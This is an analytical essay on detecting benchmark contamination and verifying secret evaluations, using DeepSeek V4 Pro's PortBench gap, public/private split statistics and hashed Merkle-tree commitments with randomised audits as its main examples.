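Averaging the five American models is less arbitrary than choosing one. GLM-5.2 is better left out of the average, because anyone who suspects DeepSeek of training on the test may also suspect GLM's developer, Z.ai. The American models' scores drop by an average of 0.94 logits, which implies that DeepSeek V4 Pro's public score is inflated by 7 points. Without GPT-5.5, that estimate falls to 3 points.

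The uncertainty is much larger than these estimates. The published standard errors alone give a 95% range of −4 to +20 points around the estimate of 7, where a negative number means that DeepSeek V4 Pro fell less than the average American model would have. This range treats 0.94 as the drop that any uncontaminated model would show, apart from measurement error. But the American models' drops vary from 0.18 to 1.48, and nobody knows where between those values an uncontaminated DeepSeek V4 Pro would be.

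Allowing for those differences makes the range very wide. If the five American models are a random sample, a sixth model of the same sort would have a 95% chance of a drop between −0.6 and 2.5 logits. A model that scored 73.6% on SWE-bench Verified could then score anywhere from 18% to 84% on PortBench without being unusual. The range includes a drop of zero, so inflation could account for the entire 30 points. GPT-5.5's drop is less than one standard error from zero, so a model with no drop is plausible.

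More reference models would narrow the 95% range for the next model, up to a point. With 30 American models that varied as much as these five, the range would still be about 1.1 logits either side of the average, because adding models improves the estimate of the average but does not make the models more alike. Its width comes mostly from real differences between models, so a larger PortBench would not narrow it much.

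### What the calculation takes for granted

Comparing scores in logits relies on the same one-parameter formula that CAISI uses, in which every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. If PortBench tasks separate them more sharply, weaker models will fall further for that reason alone, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was among the weaker models on the public benchmark. The spread of task difficulties also matters, because two suites with different spreads would show different gaps in logits for the same difference in ability. Suppose half the tasks in a suite have a difficulty of −2 and the other half 2. Two models with abilities of 1 and 2 would score 61% and 74%, a difference of only 0.6 logits, although their abilities differ by a full logit.

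A rough check is to estimate how sharply PortBench separates the models by fitting a straight line through the five American results in logits. The line predicts 51% for DeepSeek V4 Pro on PortBench, compared with 52% if we assume equal drops, so the assumption makes little difference to the prediction. But with only five points, the slope is very uncertain, at 1.1 with a standard error of 0.6, so we cannot confirm the assumption from these data.

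Partial credit on PortBench is a harder problem, because a few perfect ports can produce the same score, and therefore the same logit, as many half-finished ones.

The standard errors give a hint about which is closer to the truth. The square of a standard error is the variance of the task scores divided by the number of tasks. If GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 attempted the same tasks, the number of tasks cancels when one compares the two models. Relative to the largest variance its average allows, GLM-5.2's scores are about twice as spread out as GPT-5.5's:

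(0.045²/0.243) / (0.026²/0.172) ≈ 2.1.

GLM-5.2's ports were therefore closer to all or nothing, while GPT-5.5 more often completed most of a port it did not finish. An outright failure could come from a program that never compiled, which is a lack of skill; from tokens that ran out before anything worked, which may be an elicitation problem; or from a run that crashed, which is an evaluator's mistake. The inference also depends on CAISI having calculated the errors the same way for both models.

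Ceilings on achievable scores can raise or lower the estimated inflation. If faulty tests make some SWE-bench Verified tasks impossible, the best achievable score is below 100%, and the top models are closer to perfect than their percentages suggest. With a ceiling of 93%, dividing each public score by 0.93 before taking logits reduces the estimated inflation for DeepSeek V4 Pro from 7 points to less than 1. If PortBench has a ceiling of 85% and SWE-bench Verified has none, the estimate rises to about 18 points. Mythos Preview's scores of 90% and 80% are compatible with both assumptions.

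The reference models may also be contaminated, since OpenAI found memorised solutions in American models. If leaked answers raised every model's public score by a similar amount in logits, every drop would grow by that amount, and comparing the models would not reveal it. The calculation can therefore test only whether DeepSeek V4 Pro's score is inflated by more than the others'. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro's drop looks normal next to Opus 4.8's, but Opus 4.8 may have dropped so far because its own public score is inflated.

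### MCP-Atlas, a benchmark split at random

Many of these problems disappear if the public and secret tasks come from the same pool. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built this way, mostly by researchers at Scale AI. It tests how well agents use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to services such as search engines and databases. In one task, the agent must find the abstract of a research paper on advertising and then search a company's records for its most engaging campaign. A judging model compares the agent's answer with a list of facts it should contain, and the agent passes if the answer covers at least 75% of them.

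Bandi and colleagues randomly split 1,000 expert-written tasks into 500 public and 500 private ones, so the two halves differ in kind and difficulty only by chance. The same grader scored both halves, and each model used the same scaffold on both. The private half is therefore close to a matched control, unlike PortBench.

Bandi and colleagues tested 20 models. All but one did better on the public half, and the gaps clustered by developer:

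| Developer | Average public score minus private score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8.4 points |
| Google | 5.2 points |
| Anthropic | 4.8 points |
| Open-source models (GLM and Kimi) | 3.8 points |

The individual gaps ranged from −0.8 points, for Kimi K2.5, to 9.6 points, for an OpenAI model, and did not correlate with how good the models were overall.

Models from one developer share much of their training data, so contamination should produce a pattern like this. Bandi and colleagues still do not infer memorisation from it. They call the gaps "an audit signal rather than evidence of contamination", since the comparison involves few models and the groups are uneven in size. They say the gaps could also come from how the tasks happened to fall into the two halves, or from how each provider's models were tested.

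Chance is a better explanation than it may seem. For a model that passes 65% of the tasks, about the average, the standard error of the difference between the halves is

√(0.65 × 0.35 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 0.03,

or 3 points. If the public half happened to be easier, nearly every model would do better on it, so the fact that 19 of 20 models did so is much less impressive than 19 separate results would be. The average gap across the models is about 6 points, and a difference of at least that size, in one direction or the other, would arise in roughly one random split in 20. That is unusual but not extraordinary.

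The developers' models have different strengths, and luck could have put more of the tasks that suit OpenAI's models in the public half. That could explain why OpenAI's gaps are larger than Anthropic's, whereas a public half that is equally easy for all models would not. Six models from one company tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so they provide much less evidence than six independent observations. Differences in how providers connect their models to tools are a less likely explanation, because they would have to affect public and private tasks differently, and it is hard to see why they would after a random split.

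Even if leaks caused all of the largest gap, that gap is only a third the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro's 30-point drop. The results also don't support the idea that public tasks inflate Chinese models' scores in particular, since the open-source models were all Chinese and had the smallest average gap. The caution that Bandi and colleagues show should apply even more strongly to PortBench, which has far fewer tasks than the public benchmark it is compared with, uses a different grader and tests a different kind of work.

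DeepSeek V4 Pro was not among the 20 models. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that it scored 73.6% on the public half and cites this result, along with another tool-use benchmark, as evidence of "excellent generalization capability". The public score cannot establish that without a private score to compare it with. Scale AI could run the model on both halves, using its own servers to keep the private tasks secret, and compare the gap between its two scores with the gaps for the other 20 models.

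## What sample tasks, metadata and difficulty statistics can decide

An evaluator can keep its tasks secret and still publish a lot about them. Truong and colleagues, who want benchmarks to have private content and a public design, give two precedents. The College Board, which runs the SAT college admissions exam in the US, keeps the current questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications of what the exam covers and studies of how well scores predict college grades. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, tests companies' face recognition software on images that it often keeps secret even after the test is over, but it publishes its procedures, error measures and analyses of demographic bias.

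CAISI has published much less about PortBench, and nothing comparable to the SAT's validity studies. For example, it has not published evidence that models with high PortBench scores are better at porting real software.

The proposal leaves unclear whether evaluators should publish the rule for judging an answer. Truong and colleagues count this rule as private content, but they also list scoring criteria among the things an evaluator should make public. A strict grader is one possible explanation for a low score on a secret test, so outsiders need to know the rule. An evaluator could publish, for example, whether error messages must match word for word, and still keep the test cases secret.

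### Sample tasks

If CAISI published a PortBench task with its hidden tests, an outsider could write a correct port in an unusual style and check whether the tests accepted it. They could also run DeepSeek V4 Pro on the task in a richer scaffold, with a larger token budget, or through DeepSeek's own service. Sample tasks can provide evidence about the grader, elicitation and evaluator error. They would also show whether the programs come from well-known open-source projects that models may have memorised.

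CAISI itself recommended something similar in its 2025 advice on preventing cheating, where it wrote that evaluators could share data on "a representative subset of tasks" and still keep a held-out test set. It gave the example of SWE-bench, whose public records of past runs let outsiders work out how much a loophole in the projects' version histories had affected the leaderboard.

Even a small sample says a lot about the grader. Suppose 30% of a suite's tasks are faulty, about the share OpenAI estimated for the public part of SWE-Bench Pro. The chance that ten randomly chosen tasks include at least one faulty one is

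1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%.

If outsiders checked ten random tasks carefully and found no faults, they could be 95% confident that less than about 26% of the suite was faulty.

Ten tasks provide much less evidence about elicitation. Suppose an outsider runs a model on each task in two scaffolds, and the difference in results has a standard deviation of 50 points from task to task. The standard error of the average difference is then 50/√10, or about 16 points. If elicitation explained everything, DeepSeek V4 Pro would have to gain 27 points more than GPT-5.5, but even a 27-point gain would be less than two standard errors.

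These calculations only work if the evaluator chooses the tasks at random. Someone who picks examples by hand will tend to choose short ones that are easy to explain, and will sensibly check them for mistakes before publishing. Outsiders will then find no faults in the ten examples, however many there are in the rest of the suite. An evaluator may also prefer to publish tasks it no longer uses, which it may have dropped because they were broken or too easy. Hand-picked examples still show what the tasks look like.

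The remedy is for the evaluator to draw the sample at random and publish every task drawn, including the embarrassing ones. So that a small sample covers the whole range of task lengths, it can draw a few tasks at random from each length band. Outsiders would still have to trust that the draw was random, unless the evaluator drew from a list it had committed to in advance.

### Whether MirrorCode can stand in for PortBench

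If outsiders can find a public benchmark that tests the same kind of work, they don't have to wait for CAISI to publish samples. One candidate is MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR and announced in *The Epoch Brief* in June 2026. The agent has to reproduce an existing command-line program in a specified programming language. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* states that 22 of the 25 target programs are public, each with versions in six languages, for a total of 132 public tasks.

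MirrorCode resembles PortBench in several ways. Both involve command-line programs and use hidden tests, and both run the models in a simple ReAct agent from Inspect. The differences are larger than they look:

| | PortBench | MirrorCode |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent starts with | a working version in one language | documentation, example tests and a program it can run but not read |
| Score for a task | percentage of hidden tests passed | success only if every test passes |
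| Limit per attempt | 1 million weighted tokens | 10 billion tokens and 7 days |

Epoch AI explains that a MirrorCode agent, which doesn't have the source code, has to devise a structure for the whole program "rather than merely translating the code piece-by-piece". A PortBench agent has a reference implementation, presumably including its source code, so piece-by-piece translation may be enough.

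The scoring rules can also give opposite impressions of the same work. One MirrorCode target is gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it without AI, while Anthropic's Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. The best AI versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests. MirrorCode counts that as a failure, but it would score 99.95% under PortBench's rule.

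The token limits are also very far apart, even after CAISI's discount for text an agent reads. If an agent's tokens were split as in the earlier hacking example, CAISI's formula would count MirrorCode's limit of 10 billion tokens as about 370 million. The two benchmarks may also rank models differently. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led MirrorCode with 56%. On PortBench, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 by at least 17 points. Opus 4.7 has no published PortBench score, so this comparison is only suggestive.

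MirrorCode is therefore too different from PortBench to predict a PortBench score, but outsiders could make it more similar. The target programs are open source, so a tester could give the agent the original code. The tester could also cut the token budget and award partial credit. *RepoMod-Bench* (2026) would need fewer changes. Agents receive a program's source code and must translate it into another language with identical command-line behaviour, and the tests stay outside the agent's workspace until grading.

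Suppose someone ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 on such a benchmark, with a generous budget and the scaffold that suits each model best. If DeepSeek V4 Pro still trailed by about 34 points, as it did on PortBench, the most likely explanation would be that it is worse at porting. If it trailed by only 7 points, as it did on SWE-bench Verified, CAISI's grader, budget or servers would become more likely explanations for the PortBench gap.

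Public porting tasks can leak too, which would complicate the second result. Epoch AI acknowledges that models have probably seen the original code of MirrorCode's targets in training. But models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on others they seemed to remember. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation may have helped but did not dominate the results.

### Metadata and the mix of tasks

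*Metadata* describe tasks without revealing them. They might include how long each task takes a person, which programming languages it uses and what kind of program it concerns. If an evaluator publishes how common each kind of task is in the secret suite, outsiders can *reweight* the public results by calculating what a model's public score would have been if the public benchmark had the same mix.

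Suppose a model solves 85% of the short tasks and 40% of the long ones on a public benchmark, where 80% of the tasks are short. Its public score is

0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 40 = 76%.

The secret suite has 30% short tasks and 70% long ones. With that mix, the same solve rates would give

0.3 × 85 + 0.7 × 40 = 53.5%.

If the model scores 52% on the secret suite, the mix accounts for almost all of the 24-point drop. If it scores 35%, the mix accounts for 22.5 points of the drop, leaving 18.5 for other causes.

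The prediction of 53.5% is uncertain because, if the public benchmark has 500 tasks, only 100 of them are long. With 80 tasks in the secret suite, the difference between the predicted and actual scores has a standard error of about 6 points. The 18.5-point gap would be about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

It would help even more if the evaluator published the model's secret score for each band. An overall score of 35% can arise in very different ways:

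| Secret suite | Short tasks | Long tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted from public results | 85% | 40% | 53.5% |
| Shortfall only on long tasks | 85% | about 14% | 35% |
| Equal shortfall on both | 66.5% | 21.5% | 35% |

The middle row would suggest a token limit, a fault that appears only in long runs, or secret tasks longer than the public "long" ones. The bottom row would fit contamination or a strict grader better, because either can affect scores on tasks of any length.

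Reweighting only works for kinds of task that both suites contain. SWE-bench Verified has no porting tasks and uses only Python, so it provides no solve rate to apply to a port from Python to Rust. Human time estimates for PortBench would help only a little, because SWE-bench Verified has few long tasks. A public porting benchmark would be a much better starting point if CAISI published the size of its programs and the languages involved.

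The model may also have remembered some of the short public tasks. In that case, the 85% solve rate and the prediction based on it are too high, and contamination accounts for part of the 18.5 points. Someone defending a model can also keep regrouping the tasks until the shortfall disappears. Testers can prevent this by choosing the groups before they see the results and applying them to every model. A shortfall that appears for DeepSeek V4 Pro but not for the reference models needs an explanation specific to that model.

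### Solve rates for anonymous tasks

An evaluator can publish detailed results without describing the tasks. It would release a table with a row for each task, labelled only by a number such as "Task 17", and a column for each model. Each cell would show how often the model solved the task, or the average credit it earned on it.

Outsiders need a link between such results and a public benchmark to compare them. Exam designers often create one by including a few identical questions in two versions of a test. An evaluator can do the same by running every model on some public tasks, called *anchor tasks*, under the same conditions as the secret ones.

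Suppose three reference models have abilities of 2, 1 and 0 logits on the anchor tasks, and solve Task 17 in 73%, 50% and 27% of their attempts. Each result implies a difficulty of 1 logit under the one-parameter formula. A new model with an ability of 1.5 logits on the anchor tasks should then solve Task 17 about 62% of the time. The new model's expected score is the average of these probabilities across all the secret tasks.

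If the model scores well below the predicted score, the difficulty of the secret tasks is not the reason. It may have memorised the anchor tasks, which would make its ability look too high, or it may be weak at this kind of work. Evaluators can reduce the risk of memorisation by writing new anchor tasks. Two institutes could also share a few secret tasks as anchors.

CAISI already has the data for much of this analysis. It built its ability scale by fitting the formula to 35 models' scores on individual tasks, which also produced a difficulty estimate for each task. It could publish the PortBench estimates under anonymous labels without running new tests.

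The individual results can also help find faults. If strong models fail a task more often than weak ones, the grader may be wrong. But a few tasks will look like this by chance. Suppose a strong and a weak model each attempt a task five times, and both really succeed half the time. The weak model will succeed at least three more times than the strong one on about 5% of such tasks. Among 80 such tasks, about four would raise a false alarm. The evaluator would have to read each suspicious task and its tests, then publish how many were broken.

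Faulty tasks can also hide real differences between models. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites a cleaned-up version of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected version.

When every model fails a task, the statistics cannot show whether the task is hard or broken. Stanford AIMS Lab publishes questions with each model's answer. In one, the models had to choose the code for a hacking technique from a standard catalogue, and all five got it wrong. Because the question and the expected answer are public, anyone can check that answer against the catalogue. If the only public information were a row of statistics labelled "Task 17", outsiders would have to ask the evaluator whether the expected answer was right.

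For elicitation, the most useful extra column would show how many attempts reached the token limit and how much credit they had earned by then. Suppose 15% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's PortBench attempts ran out of tokens, with an average credit of 20%. Even if a larger budget turned all of them into perfect ports, the model's score would rise by only

0.15 × (100 − 20) = 12 points.

That would rule out the token limit as a full explanation of the gap with GPT-5.5. If 50% of the attempts had run out of tokens, the possible gain would be 40 points, and CAISI would need to rerun those attempts with more tokens to measure the actual gain.

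How an evaluator treats unfinished attempts can change a ranking. *GIM* reports that 2.3% of GPT-5.4's attempts failed at its highest reasoning setting. Counting these attempts as wrong put that setting below the next one down, while treating them as missing put it above. Treating an attempt as missing is right when a server crashed, but more doubtful when the agent used up its budget, since finishing within the budget may be part of the task.

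Contamination should show up in the public results as success on tasks that are too hard for the model. Suppose a model has an ability of 1, and ten public tasks have a difficulty of 4. The model should solve each task about 5% of the time, so its chance of solving five or more is about 1 in 20,000 if the attempts are independent. GPT-5.2 showed this pattern when it solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

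The model might also have an unusual skill that those tasks happen to need. A matched control, with unpublished tasks of the same kind and difficulty, would help distinguish such a skill from memorisation. Looking for surprising successes also fails if most models have memorised the same tasks, because the tasks will then look easy and no model's success will stand out.

CAISI could publish this part of the evidence without revealing anything about PortBench, because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are already public. ARC Prize does this for its public tasks, publishing the models' outputs, costs and scores on each one.

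### How large a gap is normal

Even when no tasks have leaked, a model rarely gets exactly the same score on public and secret tasks. Meta's benchmark *GIM* shows how large this ordinary difference can be. Meta released 615 of the 820 problems and kept 205 private, and the ability estimates from the two sets had a correlation of about 0.97.

Across the 47 model configurations, the median gap between the two estimates was about 0.13 logits, and about 95% of the gaps were below 0.45. These gaps are small compared with the difference of about 3 logits between the strongest and weakest configurations.

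All 820 problems were still private when Meta ran these tests, so the models had no public copies to memorise. The results are useful as a baseline for later models, which may have trained on the 615 released problems, but they cannot show that models resist contamination.

Measuring difficulty before release also helps to detect leaks that benefit every model equally, which comparing models with one another would miss. Meta fixed the difficulties beforehand, so a later generation of models that had all trained on the public part should score higher on it than those difficulties predict.

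Meta plans to review any model whose gap is more than twice its standard error. About 5% of clean models, or two or three of 47, would exceed that threshold by chance, so a flag alone doesn't prove contamination. Meta also develops some of the models on the leaderboard, and outsiders cannot check the private questions. *GIM* uses single questions and answers. Agents' scores vary for more reasons, so the normal gap for an agent benchmark could be much larger.

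ARC Prize publishes the gap it considers normal for each version of its benchmark. On ARC-AGI-1, the public tasks are easier, and it accepts a difference of up to 10 points. On ARC-AGI-2, the limit is 3 points. On ARC-AGI-3, the public games are harder, so models should score higher on the semi-private set, by up to 15 points. A public score 7 points above the secret one would be normal on ARC-AGI-1, suspicious on ARC-AGI-2 and in the wrong direction on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize also watches for gaps that shrink over time, because they can mean the secret tasks have started to leak.

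CAISI could create a similar baseline by publishing a random part of PortBench after measuring the difficulty of every task. It could then compare future models' scores on the published and unpublished parts, which would test for contamination much more directly than a comparison with SWE-bench Verified.

### What a developer could train on

Sample tasks reveal the most. A developer can train on them, so the evaluator has to stop counting them in the secret score. If PortBench has about 80 tasks, publishing ten would remove an eighth of the suite from that score. A developer could also write thousands of similar tasks, which would help its models on the tasks that are still secret.

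That second risk is smaller than it sounds, because CAISI has already announced that PortBench tests porting command-line tools. Anyone can collect open-source programs and turn them into porting tasks, and *RepoMod-Bench* and MirrorCode show how. Ten samples would mainly reveal details such as the size of the programs and the style of the tests. The evaluator can withhold the reference solutions or, as CAISI suggests, share them only with people who ask.

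Metadata can help a developer decide what to train its model on, even though they contain no answers. If CAISI announced that 70% of its ports were into Rust, a developer might train its model on Rust and neglect other languages. Truong and colleagues cite an economic model in which people spread their effort more widely when they don't know which measures will count most. Publishing broad bands, such as "between half and three-quarters of the tasks", would preserve some of that uncertainty while still allowing a rough reweighting.

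Anonymous solve rates give a developer almost nothing to train on, but they are not completely safe. If the provider of an American model had kept records of the test, it could match the token count of each run to a published table to work out which row belonged to which task, and so where its model had failed. CAISI can make this harder by rounding the figures and leaving out exact token counts. *GIM* is stricter and publishes no results for individual private problems, so that nobody can reverse-engineer them.

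For PortBench, the anonymous solve rates are the best place to start. Releasing them reveals little about the secret tasks, and they help assess four of the five explanations: difficulty, grading, elicitation and, together with public results, contamination. They are less useful for detecting evaluator error, because a subtle server fault can look just like a model that is bad at long tasks. Outsiders would need to rerun some sample tasks on other servers to find such a fault.

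Cruz and Aji propose an "LLM Olympiad" in which organisers would announce the rules in advance but keep the tasks, and even the types of task, secret until after the evaluation. Developers would submit a fixed version of each model, and the organisers would run all of them in the same scaffold. The organisers would then release all the tasks, the grader and the scaffold, so they could not hand-pick a sample and outsiders could check every result.

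The main drawback is that each set of tasks works only once. Meta spent about 11 hours of human work on each *GIM* problem, so replacing 80 of them would take almost 900 hours, and a port with hundreds of hidden tests could easily take longer to prepare than one of those problems. CAISI would also have to rerun older models on every new set so that its estimates of how far one country's models lag behind another's stay comparable over time.

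## What hashed commitments to secret tasks can prove

If CAISI published ten PortBench tasks tomorrow, outsiders would have to take its word that those tasks were in the suite when DeepSeek V4 Pro was tested. With a *commitment*, they could check this themselves, because the evaluator publishes a short code computed from the secret files and later reveals some of the files for anyone to check against it. CAISI says it pre-committed to its benchmark suite, but it published no such code.

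### Sealing a suite step by step

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a hash of 64 characters, and changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash. The method assumes that nobody can work back from a hash to the file, or find two files with the same hash.

Suppose a suite has four tasks, and the third is the repair to addtime. H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end.

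1. The evaluator puts everything that belongs to each task in a folder and hashes the folder. Call the result for addtime h₃.
2. It draws a long random number for each task, called a *salt*, and hashes the two together: L₃ = H(salt₃ ‖ h₃). This is the task's leaf.
3. It hashes the leaves in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash is left: N₁₂ = H(L₁ ‖ L₂), N₃₄ = H(L₃ ‖ L₄) and R = H(N₁₂ ‖ N₃₄). The structure is a *Merkle tree*, and R is its root.
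4. It publishes R and the number of tasks, with a date.
5. To open addtime later, it reveals the folder, the salt, L₄ and N₁₂. Anyone can then recompute L₃, N₃₄ and R, and compare R with the published root.

The other three tasks stay secret. With 200 tasks, the evaluator would have to reveal eight extra hashes, or 256 bytes, to open one of them. The formal definition in *PrivaDE* (2025) also hashes each item's position into its leaf, so that nobody can pass off task 3 as task 7. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) also uses a Merkle tree so that one side can open chosen entries in a list without revealing the rest.

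The date of a hash has to come from someone other than the evaluator. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) hashes its predictions about which research topics will grow and uses a service called OpenTimestamps to record the hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain.

A good commitment is *hiding*, meaning the published code reveals nothing about the tasks, and *binding*, meaning the evaluator cannot later produce different tasks that match it. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) compares a commitment to a locked box that the evaluator hands over at the start. The recipient cannot see inside, and the evaluator can supply the key later but cannot change the contents.

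### Why the salt, the environment and the grader matter

Without salts, the commitment would not hide tasks that someone can guess. Suppose every prompt has the form "Port this tool from Python to Rust", and there are 2,000 well-known tools and 30 pairs of languages, for a total of 60,000 possible prompts. The software in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) salts and hashes 100,000 items in about 0.2 seconds on a laptop, so a developer could hash every possible prompt and see which ones matched. A secret 32-byte salt makes this infeasible, because the developer would have to guess the salt as well.

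A folder that includes hundreds of unpublished tests is hard to guess even without a salt. But the developer of a closed model may have a log of the prompts it received during testing. If the evaluator had hashed each prompt separately without a salt, the developer could hash the prompts in its log, compare the results with the published hashes, and learn which requests belonged to the test.

The folder has to include the grader. If an evaluator hashed only the prompts, it could read the attempts at addtime and then add a test for a warning message that nobody had asked for, turning successes into failures while every published hash still matched. The folder also has to include the task environment, since a different library version or a lower memory limit can change a result. The evaluator needs to hash the finished environment, not just the installation script, if the script downloads the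 latest version of a package. It should also hash the scaffold, the token budget and the number of attempts.

Committing to a grader is harder when the grader is a language model run by another company, because the evaluator has no model file to hash. The evaluator can still commit to the grades. In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026), a judging model commits to a salted score for each answer before it is given the name of the model that wrote the answer.

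### What a sealed suite rules out

Suppose a model solves 100 of 200 tasks, scoring 50%. An evaluator who wanted a lower score could quietly discard 20 of the tasks the model solved and report 80 out of 180, or 44%. If the evaluator had published the root and the number of tasks beforehand, and had to report a result for every numbered task, outsiders would see that 20 results were missing. They would also detect a swapped or rewritten task if the evaluator opened it.

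An evaluator that has published a hash of its secret tasks could still remove or regrade broken ones, as the HAL team did with CORE-Bench, but it would have to disclose the changes and could publish the score with and without them.

If an evaluator publishes a hash of its task suite before a model comes out, it can't have chosen the tasks because that model fails them. It is too late to show this for PortBench and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A hash published now would help only with later comparisons, for instance by showing that the next Chinese and American models were tested on the same tasks.

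A commitment doesn't show that the tasks are good. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* says that sealing proves that a list existed at a date, "not that it is right". If a hidden test requires two spaces where the prompt asks for one, the commitment preserves the mistake. It also doesn't show that the tasks stayed secret, that their solutions are missing from public code, or that the evaluator ran the model properly.

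An evaluator can also bias a suite before sealing it, and the commitment will still be valid. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which two equally able models each solve half of a large pool of tasks. If the evaluator keeps only tasks that model A solves and model B fails, A scores 100% and B scores 0%. The paper criticises the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam for a milder bias. Its organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had failed, which puts those five at a disadvantage against any newer model.

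*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's decisions about job applicants, borrowers and patients change with the name on the file. It keeps some tasks secret and commits to them by publishing a manifest with the secret set's size, its mix of domains and difficulties, its construction rules, a shortened hash of each item and a hash of the whole file. Morla and colleagues state that the manifest does not establish that the items are well made. For that they rely on experts, who agreed with 40 of their 48 difficulty labels.

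Shortening the hashes makes the commitment less binding. The benchmark's public profiles have 16-character (64-bit) hashes. If the private items use the same length, a dishonest organiser could prepare two versions of an item with the same hash after roughly 2³², or 4 billion, attempts, which a computer can easily make. The whole-file hash would reveal the swap, but only to someone who saw the entire file. A Merkle tree with full-length hashes avoids this problem. Despite the benchmark's name, each test is a single call to a model that runs no tools, so this is not yet a commitment to agent tasks. All the scores published with the benchmark are self-reported, so nobody has independently verified a result on the private part.

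### Opening tasks at random

Opening some of the sealed tasks lets outsiders look for the faults that a commitment alone would hide. If k of n tasks are faulty and the evaluator opens m at random, the chance that at least one faulty task is among them is

1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m tasks from n. For a suite of 200 tasks, this gives:

| Faulty tasks | 10 opened | 20 opened | 50 opened |
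|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.5%) | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| 10 (5%) | 41% | 66% | 95% |
| 20 (10%) | 66% | 89% | 99.8% |
| 60 (30%) | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If 10 of 200 secret tasks (5%) are impossible, opening ten tasks at random will usually reveal none of them. This hardly matters for explaining a large divergence, because those tasks can lower a score by at most 5 points. Impossible tasks could account for a 30-point drop only if they made up at least 30% of the suite, and opening ten at random would then almost certainly reveal one.

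Reviewers can open a faulty task and still miss the fault. If they recognise 70% of the faulty tasks they see, the chance of finding at least one among ten opened tasks falls from 97% to about 91% when 30% of the suite is faulty, and from 41% to about 30% when 5% is faulty.

Rajore and colleagues use the same arithmetic to give a guarantee. If more than 5% of a suite's tasks were faulty, an auditor checking 100 at random would have less than a 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006 chance of finding no fault, so a clean check is strong evidence that at least 95% are good. That standard suits a benchmark with thousands of questions. PortBench probably has around 100 tasks at most, so CAISI would have to reveal nearly all of them to meet it.

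An evaluator might also refuse to open an embarrassing task, or might have sealed a meaningless number in place of a task it had not yet written. Karamuk and colleagues therefore count any selected task as a failure if the evaluator cannot or will not open it.

### Sealing many suites and showing the best

All of this assumes that the evaluator made only one commitment. An evaluator could secretly seal ten suites of 100 tasks each, run a model on all ten, and reveal only the suite with the lowest score. If each score has a standard error of 5 points, the lowest of ten will be 1.54 × 5 ≈ 8 points below the true rate on average. The published root would still have a correct date, and every opened task would match it. A blockchain timestamp doesn't prevent this, since it shows that a hash existed but not that it was the only one.

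The same trick defeats the random audit. Changing the salts gives the same tasks a new root. If the draw depends on the root, each new root produces a different sample, and the evaluator can publish the one that misses the bad tasks. If an audit catches a bad suite with probability P, the chance of escaping with g secret tries is

1 − P^g.

If 5% of the suite's 200 tasks are faulty, five tries raise the chance of escaping detection from 59% to 99%. If 30% are faulty, five tries raise it from 3% to only 12%, but 27 tries would raise it to about 50%, and a computer could make thousands.

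Karamuk and colleagues designed a system called NoCherry to prevent this. It has two parts:

- A public *randomness beacon*, run jointly by many organisations, produces an unpredictable number every three seconds. The evaluator registers its commitment with several independent servers, and a number that the beacon has not yet produced determines which tasks it must open. Neither the evaluator nor the auditor can steer the draw.
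- The servers act as a registry. The auditor decides in advance which servers must confirm the commitment and what name it will have, such as "PortBench, 2026 edition". Each server accepts only one commitment under that name, so a second cannot collect all the required receipts as long as one of the servers is honest.

The evaluator sees the draw before anyone else, so it might abandon an unlucky one, blame a server failure and start again under a new name. To prevent this, the auditor later asks every server for any commitment registered under the original name. The audit fails if one exists and the evaluator has not produced the full evidence for it.

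The registry cannot stop an evaluator from inventing new identities, each with its own names. This is a serious problem for anonymous participants but a small one for a government agency, because it can announce a single name before it seals anything.

Secret retries also weaken the deterrent. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that when an audit opens a tenth of the tasks, the penalty for being caught must be at least nine times what the evaluator gains from one bad task. If the evaluator can make five secret tries, the penalty must be about 100,000 times the gain.

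NoCherry has so far been tested with three servers on a local testbed and a live beacon. The main concern was that some servers might receive a commitment before a beacon update and others after it, and so draw different samples. With a fix for this, all 807 accepted submissions used the same draw on every server that accepted them. The first planned use is a video benchmark, not an agent suite.

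### Proving that the sealed tasks produced the score

An evaluator could commit to a good test suite, pass the audit, and then test the model on a different suite. Rajore and colleagues warn about this and suggest that the evaluator prove it used the committed tasks with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. They proposed the audit but did not try it.

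*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) implements such proofs for the opposite case, where the model is secret and the test is public. A developer publishes a hash of the model's weights and proves that a model with that hash produced the reported answers. For private tests, the paper only suggests publishing a hash of the dataset along with proofs of selected facts about it. It notes that a score on a private benchmark is otherwise "information-free in a vacuum".

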